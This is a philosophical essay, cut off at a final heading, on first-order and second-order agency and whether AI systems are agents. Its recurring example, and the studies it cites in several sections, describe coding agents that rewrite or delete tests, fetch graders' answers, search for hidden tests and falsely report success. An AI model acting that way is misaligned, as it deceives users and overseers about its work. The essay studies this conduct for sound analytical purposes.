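# First-order and second-order agency, and whether a machine can be an agent

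## What the distinction is and what it is asked to decide

Agency is the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with that capacity, as opposed to something to which events merely happen. A swimmer is an agent in this sense, unlike a floating log. First-order agency is the capacity to pursue goals by guiding one's own behaviour, whether or not one ever reflects on it. Second-order agency is the capacity to examine one's own actions and motives, judge whether to act that way, and change course because of that judgement. A fox that stalks a rabbit shows first-order agency. A hunter who begins to wonder whether she should kill rabbits for sport, and gives it up, shows both kinds.

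The distinction comes from work on human action and free will, but people now apply it to machines too. Suppose a user gives an AI system a faulty program and a file of tests that compare the program's output with the correct answers, and asks the system to make the program pass. After two failed repairs, the system opens the test file, replaces the correct answers with the program's wrong ones, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. Did the system do something, or did something merely happen in it? Could it have asked itself whether it should, and is it to blame?

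The system in this example is a language-model agent. A language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software carries it out on files, programs or websites and feeds back the result. This repeats until the model outputs a message saying that the task is complete. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that humans still set most of the goals of such systems, while the systems form their own plans and sub-goals.

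*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) documents the behaviour in the example. The researchers took repair tasks from real software projects and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. No solution that followed the specification could pass, so any model that passed had taken a shortcut. The researchers told the models to leave the tests alone, and to stop and report any test that looked wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 still passed half of the tasks in the version where the tests contradicted one another, and the Claude models passed mostly by rewriting the tests.

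Those results come from 2025 models on tasks that could not be passed honestly. Where an honest solution exists, this particular shortcut looks much rarer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 clearly stated problems each, in a folder where the agents could view, edit and run every file, and found only one run in which an agent altered the testing script. Similar things also happen in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete.

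### Monitoring, evaluating and governing oneself

Second-order agency combines three capacities. Self-monitoring is representing or tracking one's own states and behaviour. Self-evaluation is judging whether one should have the motives one has or act as one does. Self-government is changing one's actions or motives because of that judgement. Self-evaluation requires self-monitoring, because judging a motive takes some representation of it, and self-government requires self-evaluation, because one cannot govern oneself by a judgement one has not made. The earlier capacities do not require the later ones, so a system can monitor itself without evaluating or governing itself.

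A thermostat that keeps a log can monitor itself quite accurately. Set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on and off, and whenever the room drifts more than a degree from the setting, it records the time and the size of the error. But it doesn't judge whether 20 degrees is a good temperature to hold, or whether an empty house is worth heating. The log also has no effect on when the heating goes on and off.

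The thermostat's "error" is only the difference between two numbers. The owner regards a large difference as bad, so the word does not show that the thermostat judges its own behaviour. An engineer could also feed the log back into the controls, so that a thermostat that keeps overshooting starts to cut off earlier. This is more than logging, but it falls short of self-government because the thermostat only corrects how it reaches the set temperature and does not evaluate the setting itself.

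Some authors draw the line in a similar place. Chai and Railton list planning and self-monitoring among seven basic dimensions of agency, and put self-reflection and self-regulation by norms on a second list of more sophisticated capacities. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead defines "reflective behavior" as monitoring and revising one's own reasoning or performance. The self-correcting thermostat would nearly count as reflective under this definition, because it monitors and revises its performance, even though the paper denies that a thermostat has agency in the stronger sense.

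The three parts also seem to occur separately in coding agents, or at least in the text they produce. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 planned to fetch the grader's precomputed answer instead of calculating one. When staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked the model whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The model reported accurately on its own plan, but that is not yet a judgement that it should drop the plan. Models may give such a report without making the judgement. CyberScoop reported that in later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, fewer than half of the models called their rule-breaking "wrong" when a user challenged them. Zhang found agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. If such reasoning counts as a judgement,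 these agents showed self-evaluation without self-government.

### Other names and other meanings

The terms "first-order agency" and "second-order agency" are not standard. Many authors speak of intentional agency, the capacity to act on intentions and for reasons, and use reflective agency for the level above it. Others use three tiers. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports one such scheme, which the philosopher Jeff Sebo presented at a symposium of the Canadian research consortium IVADO. In this scheme, minimal agency requires goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds higher-order reflection and the capacity to revise one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons. First-order agency covers both the minimal and intentional tiers.

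The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "second-order agency" in a different sense. In *Second-Order Agency* (2024), he argues that people exercise it when they decide whether and when to make their own choices. A patient who tells her doctor "you decide" exercises it, and an institution that forces her to choose for herself overrides it, which Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. The idea goes back to *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), in which Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit studied the strategies people use to avoid deciding case by case, such as adopting a rule, delegating or taking small steps. The two senses can overlap. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party because she distrusts the motives she will have at midnight is both delegating a choice and judging her own motives. But the patient may delegate because the doctor knows more, without having any view about her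 own motives.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses "order" in a third sense, to measure how much a system's handling of input depends on its own earlier states and outputs. A system could rank high on that scale through memory and adaptation without judging anything it does.

### Whether it acted, and whether it can act

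The question of whether the system did something when it edited the tests involves two problems, which Wong (2025) separates in *Interrogating artificial agency*. The problem of action is whether a given behaviour is something the system did or something that merely happened to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. If it can't, none of its behaviour is action, so the problem of action presupposes that the system can act.

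Philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action. They contrast raising a hand in greeting with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, or reasoning one's way to a solution with a solution that comes to mind while the mind wanders. They could pass over the question of what makes something an agent because their examples were healthy adult humans, whose agency was hardly ever in doubt. The prevailing view also used to be that action requires reason and reason requires language, which kept animals and infants out of the discussion. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that a theory modelled on human intentional action has trouble giving a positive account of anything simpler. Computer scientists have passed over the question too. Wong notes that Russell and Norvig, in their standard textbook, define AI as the study of agents that perceive and act,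 but never defend the assumption that the systems they describe are agents.

The problem of action looks fairly easy in the test-editing case. Unlike a disk fault that garbles the test file, the agent's rewriting of it after two failed repairs comes from the system's own processing and fits the task of getting the tests to pass. But a sceptic can accept this distinction and still deny that the system acts. One can distinguish a washing machine's spin cycle from a short circuit in the same way without supposing that washing machines act. Wong similarly argues that being able to tell a system's learned outputs from those caused by a glitch does not show that the learned ones are active in any substantial way.

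So we need a separate method for deciding what counts as an agent, and Wong finds two in the literature. Theorists who take the architectural approach start from systems that clearly are agents, try to identify the internal organisation that lets them act, and look for it in other systems. They disagree widely about whether that organisation is a faculty of reason, central control over the body's parts, or the self-maintenance of a living thing. The weakness of this approach is chauvinism, since it may rule out a system merely for having an unfamiliar internal organisation.

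In the behavioural approach, an observer studies the system much as a fieldworker would study an unknown species, asking whether it behaves as if it were acting and whether ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps make sense of what it does. Its weakness is over-attribution. Heider and Simmel showed in 1944 that people readily see agency in geometric figures moving on a screen. Wong also doubts that behaviour alone could justify a verdict of agency, because we would withdraw the verdict if we found nothing plausible inside the system to support it. Wong concludes that the two approaches have to be used together.

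Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model went looking for the answer anyway. The attempts escalated from searching the project's recorded history to searching the underlying store of old versions, and then the whole file system for newer source code or hidden tests. A fieldworker would probably describe this as the persistent and flexible pursuit of a goal. Gui calls it a shortcut learned in training, where environments did leak answers and rewarded the models for passing tests, and concludes that the search is no sign of intelligence. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the models act. People also pick up bad habits because they were rewarded for them, and they are still acting when they follow those habits.

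Wong used ChatGPT as a test case and doubted that it was an agent. Its conversation came close to passing for human, and its training by reward suggested that it had goals in some sense. But it did poorly on ARC, a set of abstraction puzzles, and in humans and higher animals a broad ability rests on specific abilities like the ones ARC tests. This objection is weaker now, because later models score much higher on ARC. Wong's other reason for doubt, that nobody understands well how the learning architecture produces the abilities we see, does not depend on scores.

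### Three claims about reflection

If the coding agent cannot reflect on what it does, the implications depend on which of three easily confused claims one accepts.

The first claim is that acting requires reflection. If so, the agent did not edit the tests in the full sense. The file changed, but there is no action to assess. The second claim is that being a person requires reflection. If so, the agent may well have edited the tests, as a fox can take a hen, and we learn only that the agent is not a person. The third claim is that being responsible requires reflection. If so, the agent may have acted, but the blame belongs to someone else, perhaps the company that trained it or the user who left it unsupervised, or to nobody.

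One can accept some of these claims and reject others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their desires move them. His argument assumes that some agents act without this concern. In everyday usage, someone can also be a person without being responsible for what they do. A four-year-old is a person, but no court would try her. The following sections therefore test the three claims separately.

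Ordinary words make it easy to confuse first-order and second-order agency. "Agent" often has implications about moral responsibility in philosophy, but usually not in computing. "Cheating" suggests guilt, yet the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies the word to models without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

Under all three claims, reflection is also only necessary, so a machine could have it and still fail to be an agent for some other reason. Some people who deny that present systems are agents give reasons that have little to do with reflection. Facal reports that at the IVADO symposium the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and merely reproduce patterns in text. Xabier Barandiaran argued that they do not maintain themselves as living things do, so no outcome matters to them. A transcript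 full of apparent self-criticism would not answer either objection, because both are about first-order agency. Answering them requires an account of what it takes to act at all.

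## What it takes to act without reflecting

There are at least five accounts of first-order agency, and none requires an agent to examine its own motives. But they differ on which machines act. Four cases show the differences: the thermostat set to 20 degrees, a spider walking across a table, a chess program, and the language-model agent that rewrote the test file. The chess program is the conventional kind. Its programmers wrote the rules into it, and it searches several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score.

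### Beliefs and desires as causes

Suppose a woman comes home in the dark, wants light in the hall, believes the switch will turn it on, and presses the switch. On the standard theory of action, which builds on Donald Davidson's work of the 1960s, pressing the switch is an action because that desire and that belief caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more carefully defines an intentional action as an event that is caused in the right way by mental states that make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view. The woman can also do things she did not intend. If the light alerts a burglar, she alerted him, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

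The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose, or arguably do anything at all. Similarly, a coding agent's long written plan to empty a test file might fill up the disk, which could corrupt that file. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, and they have been the most persistent problem for the theory.

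The woman does not have to ask herself whether her desire for light is a good one to have. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero distinguishes two senses of "intentional" that are easily confused here. The weak sense requires only a goal, and perhaps a mental representation of it. The strong sense also requires understanding one's goals as goals and being willing to give reasons for what one does. Only the strong sense comes close to second-order agency, and the standard theory does not require it.

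The theory's implications for machines depend on what it takes to have a belief. Davidson thought that it takes language, which rules out the spider. Others ascribe beliefs to an animal when doing so best explains its behaviour, but a simple drive may explain a spider's hunting as well as a desire would. Daniel Dennett holds that ascribing beliefs is appropriate when it helps to predict what a system does. The chess program easily meets that standard, since assuming that it wants to capture their queen helps its opponents predict its moves. Realists about belief also require internal states that represent the world in the right way, and they do not agree on whether the chess program or the language-model agent has them.

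### Guidance, and Frankfurt's spider

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt used the example of a spider to argue against the standard theory. A spider that walks along the ground moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them through the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not walk. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* set out the argument as follows. The same contrast between acting and mere happening exists in the lives of spiders and humans. Spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore it cannot explain it in humans either.

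Frankfurt proposed that action is behaviour whose course the agent guides. He objected that causal theories identify actions by what happened before them, whereas a person who is acting is in touch with the movement while it goes on. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A sailor who lets the wind carry her boat is still sailing it, as long as she is watching its course and ready to correct it.

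A defender of the standard theory can resist the argument by denying that the contrast is the same in both cases. Perhaps there are several kinds of agency, and the theory describes only the intentional kind. But a defender who says this concedes that something without beliefs or intentions could still act as a spider does, which is the point that matters most for machines.

Frankfurt's account is less helpful in deciding which machines these are. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* points out that it leaves open what guidance is and when we can attribute it to an agent. The thermostat corrects the room's temperature whenever it drifts, and a human body corrects its own by sweating, although a person does not sweat on purpose. So an agent's guidance must involve more than a mechanism that makes corrections. Frankfurt assumed that the spider is an agent, so in Wong's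 terms he addressed the problem of action but not the problem of agenthood. The language-model agent reads each error message and changes its next command accordingly, which looks like guidance, but Frankfurt's account does not settle whether an agent is doing the guiding.

### Systems that maintain themselves

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from very simple living things and argue that an agent must meet three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

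Individuality means the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell does this by continually rebuilding its membrane. By contrast, the table, lamp and computer in a workplace form a unit only for people who find it useful to group them. Barandiaran and his co-authors think most robots are units in much the same way.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what goes on between it and its environment. *Defining Agency* proposes that an agent does this by changing the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other, though not necessarily all the time. A cliff diver changes them by jumping, and a gliding bird by small movements of its wings. The definition does not require an agent to supply the energy for its movements, since a gliding bird gets most of that energy from the wind. Nor does it rely on statistical signs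 that the system influences its surroundings more than they influence it, since a diver in mid-air moves almost exactly like someone who has fallen off the same cliff.

Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own, so it can fail by its own standard. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors serve no goal of hers, so they are not actions. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a need of its own, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it builds itself, drives its own movement, and dies if it goes the wrong way for long enough.

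The spider passes for the same reasons. The thermostat fails because a factory built it and its owner decides what counts as an error. The chess program fails too, because losing does not make it worse off. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks". They find that it fails individuality and normativity, and partly fails asymmetry. It does not produce itself, and its output does not directly affect it. It also doesn't generate its own goals, and it is not the lasting source of its exchanges with users.

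The argument for requiring individuality is a regress. If a system is a unit only because an observer treats it as one, something must also make the observer a unit, and that cannot always be another observer. This seems right, but it shows only that some individuals must define themselves, and the regress would stop at the living people who built the robot. To conclude that the robot is not an agent, one must also assume that nothing can act if its identity depends on an observer, which the robot's defenders deny.

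The conditions do not exclude machines in principle. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that they do not mention being alive. A language-model agent that had to earn the money for its servers would come closer to meeting them, because its failures would threaten its existence. It would still not meet them as fully as a bacterium does, because it would not make its own parts.

### The textbook definition and the causal test

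Computer scientists usually use a much less demanding definition. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The textbook describes an agent's behaviour by a function that gives an action for each sequence of percepts, which are the inputs received so far. The thermostat's function gives "heat on" below 20 degrees and "heat off" otherwise. All four cases meet this definition, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) observe in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that an automatic door does too. The definition helps engineers compare designs, but it cannot settle whether a machine acts, because it leaves "acting" unexplained.

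Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a test that is nearly as easy to apply to machines and rules out more. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock of the right size can block a pipe completely, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that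 has learned of the change will go left. The chances also swap if the probability of cheese on the right stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

In the formal version, each variable in a causal model (the mouse's choice, its position, the cheese) has a second variable that sets how it depends on the others. The experimenter changes the setting for the ice or the cheese and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing also changes. Getting the cheese counts as the mouse's goal if the rule still responds to the cheese's location when getting it has no further effects. The experimenter can therefore use the test to identify the agent and its goal without assuming either at the start.

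A thermostat on its own fails this test and so is not an agent. It responds to the temperature, but the test concerns changes in what its actions do. Suppose that someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, so it switches the device on. The room falls to 17 and then to 16, and the thermostat leaves the device on because the temperature is still below 20. It will go on cooling the room for as long as the device works.

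If the designer had known that the device would be a cooler, she would have wired the thermostat the other way round, to switch on above 20 degrees and off below. The thermostat and designer together do adapt, and Kenton and his co-authors accept that this combination is an agent. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. It also means that we may learn very little about the machine from a positive verdict. A plumber who chose the rock to fit the pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together would also count as an agent.

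Other formal definitions don't depend on who made a machine or how it came about. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) bases its definition on whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs used to solve a decision problem with some facts hidden. But even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation, which is strange if agency is the capacity to act.

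Kenton and his colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning much as they treat the thermostat. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and a reward signal strengthens what worked. Training would have produced a different program in a different world, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished program generally does not, because it no longer changes. The conventional chess program does not count either, for the same reason. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, it would keep trying to avoid checkmate until a programmer stepped in.

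A language-model agent can adapt while it works, even though the numerical weights that training gave the model normally stay fixed. If a user tells it that the "save" command erases files in this project, it can avoid the command from then on. Kenton and his colleagues count humans as agents partly because we adapt when someone tells us that an action's effects have changed, so it would be odd to disqualify the model for adapting in the same way.

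A model also doesn't always need to be told what its actions do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to find this out. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve all of the environments and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard software, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A system that can do this passes the causal test by itself, at least for changes it has a chance to discover.

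The verdicts in the table are partly the authors' own and partly what follows from applying their definitions.

| Account | Thermostat | Spider | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Frankfurt's guidance | Open | Yes | Open | Open |
| Self-maintenance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Textbook definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
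| Causal test | Only with its designer | Yes, where it can learn | Only with its programmers | Yes, for changes it can discover |

### Learning, and agency in several dimensions

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, by contrast, argues that reinforcement learning can make the trained system itself an agent. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* reports his argument in two parts. First, training rewards the system for its total score over time, so the system learns to take steps that bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible, and thus becomes sensitive to the value of means to an end. Second, some of these systems also learn a model of which states follow from which actions, and choose actions by combining that model with the value of each state. Butlin concludes that such systems act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and so act for reasons.

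A system has a better claim to being an agent if it has learned for itself what its actions lead to. A conventional chess program will sacrifice a pawn now for an attack later, but its programmers supplied the rules and the method of search.

Dung accepts most of this description but not the conclusion. He thinks Butlin is describing goal-directed control, as opposed to habit. Two robots might both learn to find a charger by turning left at a fork, one by learning only that turning left is rewarded and the other by learning where each path leads and what is there. If the left charger breaks and both robots are informed, the second can turn right at once, while the first keeps turning left until enough failures retrain it. This is a real difference in agency, but Dung thinks goal-directed control falls short of acting for reasons in the traditional sense, which requires the reasons to belong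 to the system in some way.

It isn't clear from behaviour alone which of the two robots a coding agent resembles. The widening search for leaked answers that Gui observed could come from a system with a goal, but it could also be a habit, formed because training rewarded that whole sequence of searches.

Dung proposes describing a system's agency by its position on five dimensions instead of looking for a single threshold. Goal-directedness runs from reliably seeking certain states to the kind of control that the second robot has. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted, and to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human in between. Planning is the ability to pursue goals over long stretches of time. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. A person with locked-in syndrome who can move only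 her eyes has very little efficacy but scores high on the other four dimensions, and nobody would deny that she is an agent.

On this scheme, a chess engine has minimal goal-directedness and not much more. A plain chatbot lacks minimal efficacy because it only produces text for a person to act on. The same model gains it when connected to tools, because it can then do things like delete a file itself. Intentionality remains the most doubtful dimension for language-model agents. Dung thinks it may require the ability to consider one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them, which is second-order agency, but leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way.

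Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that a threshold is still necessary, because calling something an agent changes how we deal with it. People whose cat pushes things off tables stop leaving mugs there. People rely on machines but do not trust them as they trust one another, and it matters which attitude we take to a language model. Their threshold is that a system's actions and goals must always depend on what it has itself learned and done, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings, and that its actions must be able to change these in turn. They concluded in 2024 that language models did not meet this condition, but that adding a memory of past events and a set of tools might allow them to.

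The two positions are closer than they seem. Dung's profile better describes how a chess engine differs from a coding agent, but anyone deciding whether to leave the coding agent unsupervised still needs a cut-off on some of the profile's dimensions. Which dimensions need one depends on what could go wrong.

### The sceptics' premises in 2026

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also report Swanepoel's (2021) view that agents are entities that can do things with intent, and that intent requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. On this view, artificial systems are not agents, whatever they accomplish. The objection is especially hard to answer for language models. They learned from text written by people with beliefs and desires, so we should expect them to produce sentences like "I want the tests to pass", and to produce them fluently, whether or not they want anything.

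Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that Swanepoel's requirement would exclude most animals as well, and so cannot be right for agency in general. This argument works against anyone who thinks, like Davidson, that beliefs require language. It is less effective against someone who grants beliefs to cats and spiders but not to computers. A better reply is to define belief in terms that one could check in any system. Dung borrows such an account from Newen and Starzak. It requires the system to have states that carry information separately from any particular motive and have some internal structure, and to be able to combine these states and revise them in light of new evidence.

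A coding agent shows at least the outward signs of having the right kind of internal states. After reading in an error message that a file is missing, it stops looking for the fault elsewhere and uses the same information both to repair the program and to write its report. Finding out whether it has those states requires research on the model's internal workings, because we cannot tell from transcripts. So better models have not shown Swanepoel's premise to be false, but it is no longer obviously true.

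Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI lacks even the basic agency they grant to bacteria. Their case does not rest on mental states, and they say that basic agency does not require consciousness. A bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. They argue that an AI system works within "pre-programmed objectives", responds mechanically to prompts, cannot learn from experience as it happens, and does not adapt to new contexts, so it only appears to have goals.

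Some of these claims are about capacities, and they no longer hold as stated. The ARC-AGI-3 results contradict the claim that such systems do not adapt to new contexts. The claim about learning from experience holds only in a narrower form. A model's weights normally do not change as it works, so what it learns in one session is lost unless something stores it. An agent that keeps notes in a file and reads them next time partly gets around this, though a bacterium needs no such arrangement.

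Dependence on prompts has also become a weaker objection. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), argued that ChatGPT did not produce meaningful texts by itself, because a person had to find the right prompt, check the result and correct it. She concluded that the model was at most a dependent part of a collaborative agent formed with its user. That was a fair description of how people used chatbots at the time. A coding agent, however, gets most of its corrections from the program it is running, and its user may see only the final report. The user still supplies the task, but that doesn't rule out agency, since an employee who works all week on an assignment from her manager is also acting.

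The remaining claim is that the objectives come from outside. "Pre-programmed" is misleading for a language model, since nobody writes its goals line by line. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, models rewrote tests despite explicit instructions to leave them alone. The models were evidently not confined to what people had told them to do. It doesn't follow that the goal they pursued was their own, since it was shaped by training, which humans also did.

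But if an outside origin disqualified a goal, it would disqualify the bacterium's. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to seek food, and Formosa and his co-authors still treat the bacterium as an agent. They could answer that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, whereas passing the tests does nothing for the coding agent. This is a better objection, but it no longer depends on where the goal came from. It is the normativity condition of Barandiaran and his co-authors, and making the coding agent more capable would not meet it, because the agent could complete every task and be no better off.

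## Wanting to be moved by one desire rather than another

Even if the coding agent wants the tests to pass, in whatever sense it can want something, it may have no view about whether that want should decide what it does. Harry Frankfurt based his account of persons on this difference in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Philosophers at the time followed P. F. Strawson in using "person" for anything with both conscious states and bodily characteristics. Frankfurt objected that many animals fit that description but are clearly not persons. He wanted the word to mark what people find most important, and most problematic, about themselves. We generally suppose that only humans have this feature, but he thought that members of other species could in principle have it and that some humans might lack it.

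### Desires, wills and volitions

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves an agent to act, or would do so if the occasion came. A student may fully intend to finish her essay tonight but go to the pub instead because her desire to go there is stronger. Her will is then the desire to go to the pub.

A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is the more specific desire that a certain desire be one's will. If the student sits in the pub and wants her desire to finish the essay to be the one she acts on, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt reserves the word "person" for agents that have such volitions. He calls an agent with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton, and he counts very young children and all non-human animals with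 desires as wantons. He admits in a footnote that drawing the line here is somewhat arbitrary, since a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would already be very different from an ordinary animal.

Let D(x) mean that the agent desires to do x, and W(x) that this desire is the agent's will. A second-order desire is then D[D(x)], and a second-order volition is D[W(x)]. W(x) implies D(x), because a desire cannot move someone who does not have it. D[D(x)] does not imply D(x), since one can want a desire that one lacks. Frankfurt thinks that D[W(x)] normally does imply D(x), because it makes little sense to want to be moved by a desire one does not have. A possible exception he mentions is a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is. An AI assistant that wanted to want whatever its user wants would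 be in a similar position.

Frankfurt uses "want" broadly enough that someone can want a thing without feeling anything at the thought of it, without knowing that she wants it, or while sincerely believing that she doesn't. So a machine's denial that it wants anything would not settle whether it does. The essay does not take up the separate question of whether something that never feels anything could have desires.

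### The physician and the three addicts

The cases depend on the difference between freedom of action and freedom of the will. Sider's lecture handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* gives a condition for each. An agent who does A has freedom of action if she willed to do A and would have done something else if she had willed something else. She has freedom of the will if she has the will she wants and would have had a different will if she had wanted a different one.

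Frankfurt starts with a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He therefore wants a genuine desire for the drug, one that inclines him to some extent to take it, but he does not want to act on it. Getting the drug now might not satisfy any desire he has. He may even arrange things so that he cannot get the drug once the craving starts. That would limit what he can do, which Frankfurt treats as a separate matter from whether his will is free. Nothing in the story suggests that his will is unfree. The physician wants the desire to refrain to be his will, and it is, so he can be responsible for abstaining like anyone else.

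The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and he wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but he always ends up taking the drug. He has freedom of action by Sider's condition, because he would refrain if that were his will. But he cannot give himself that will, so his will is not free. In Frankfurt's terms, he has identified himself with one of his two desires and withdrawn from the other, which is why he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. (Watson doubts that one more desire, merely by being second-order, could make another desire more truly his own.) Frankfurt holds that people are morally responsible only for what they do of their own free will, which implies that this addict is not responsible for taking the drug, although he might be for having started.

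The wanton addict has the same physical condition as the unwilling addict and may have the same conflict, perhaps because conditioning has given him an aversion to the drug. He will be partly dissatisfied whichever desire he acts on, but he has no preference about which one moves him. Frankfurt says it would be misleading to call him neutral, since that suggests he has considered both desires and found them equally acceptable, when the question has never occurred to him. He lacks a free will "by default" because he has no view about what his will should be. Frankfurt does not say whether the wanton is responsible for what he does. On his account, someone who acts from a will he wanted to have acts of his own free will. The wanton cannot do this, but Frankfurt does not argue that it is the only way to act freely.

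Frankfurt's last example is an addict who is delighted to be one. If his craving began to fade, he would try to restore it. His will is not free either, because the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to. But Frankfurt argues that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is also the one he wants to be moved by. His addiction and his endorsement would each be enough to sustain the craving. So he may be responsible for taking the drug, even if someone else deliberately made him an addict and is responsible too. Responsibility therefore does not require the freedom to have had a different will.

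With T for taking the drug and R for refraining, the four cases look like this:

| Case | First-order desires | Will | Second-order desires and volitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | D(R) | W(R) | D[D(T)], D[W(R)] |
| Unwilling addict | D(T), D(R) | W(T) | D[W(R)] |
| Wanton addict | D(T), perhaps D(R) | W(T) | None |
| Willing addict | D(T) | W(T) | D[W(T)] |

The rows for the unwilling addict and a conflicted wanton differ only in the last column. Someone who saw both men hesitate and then take the drug could not tell them apart. The difference would show in their other behavior, such as whether one of them had tried to get rid of the craving.

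### Clever wantons

A wanton need not be impulsive or stupid. Frankfurt writes that it "may possess and employ rational faculties of a high order". It can put off satisfying a desire, choose between conflicting ones, and work out in detail how to get what it wants. The wanton addict may plan very carefully how to obtain his next dose, but he never considers whether his desire for the drug is a desirable one to have.

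Frankfurt thinks reason is necessary but not sufficient for being a person. It is necessary because one cannot become critically aware of one's own will without it. This matters for machines because we mostly measure how well they perform tasks. A coding agent that repairs a program over several hours, or a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, has shown that it can deliberate about means. But we could not infer from such results, however much they improved, whether the system has any second-order volitions.

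Frankfurt defines a wanton as an agent, like the fox from the first section, so he is distinguishing between two kinds of agent. Anyone who calls a machine a wanton therefore accepts that it has desires, which many sceptics will not grant. If a thermostat has no desires, it is not a wanton, because it is not an agent at all.

Frankfurt says that adults may act wantonly, more or less often, when they act on desires about which they have no second-order volitions. Most people, for example, have no view about whether their desire for tea rather than coffee should move them to act. So one such act does not make an agent a wanton, and the same would be true of a machine.

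### Preferences among preferences

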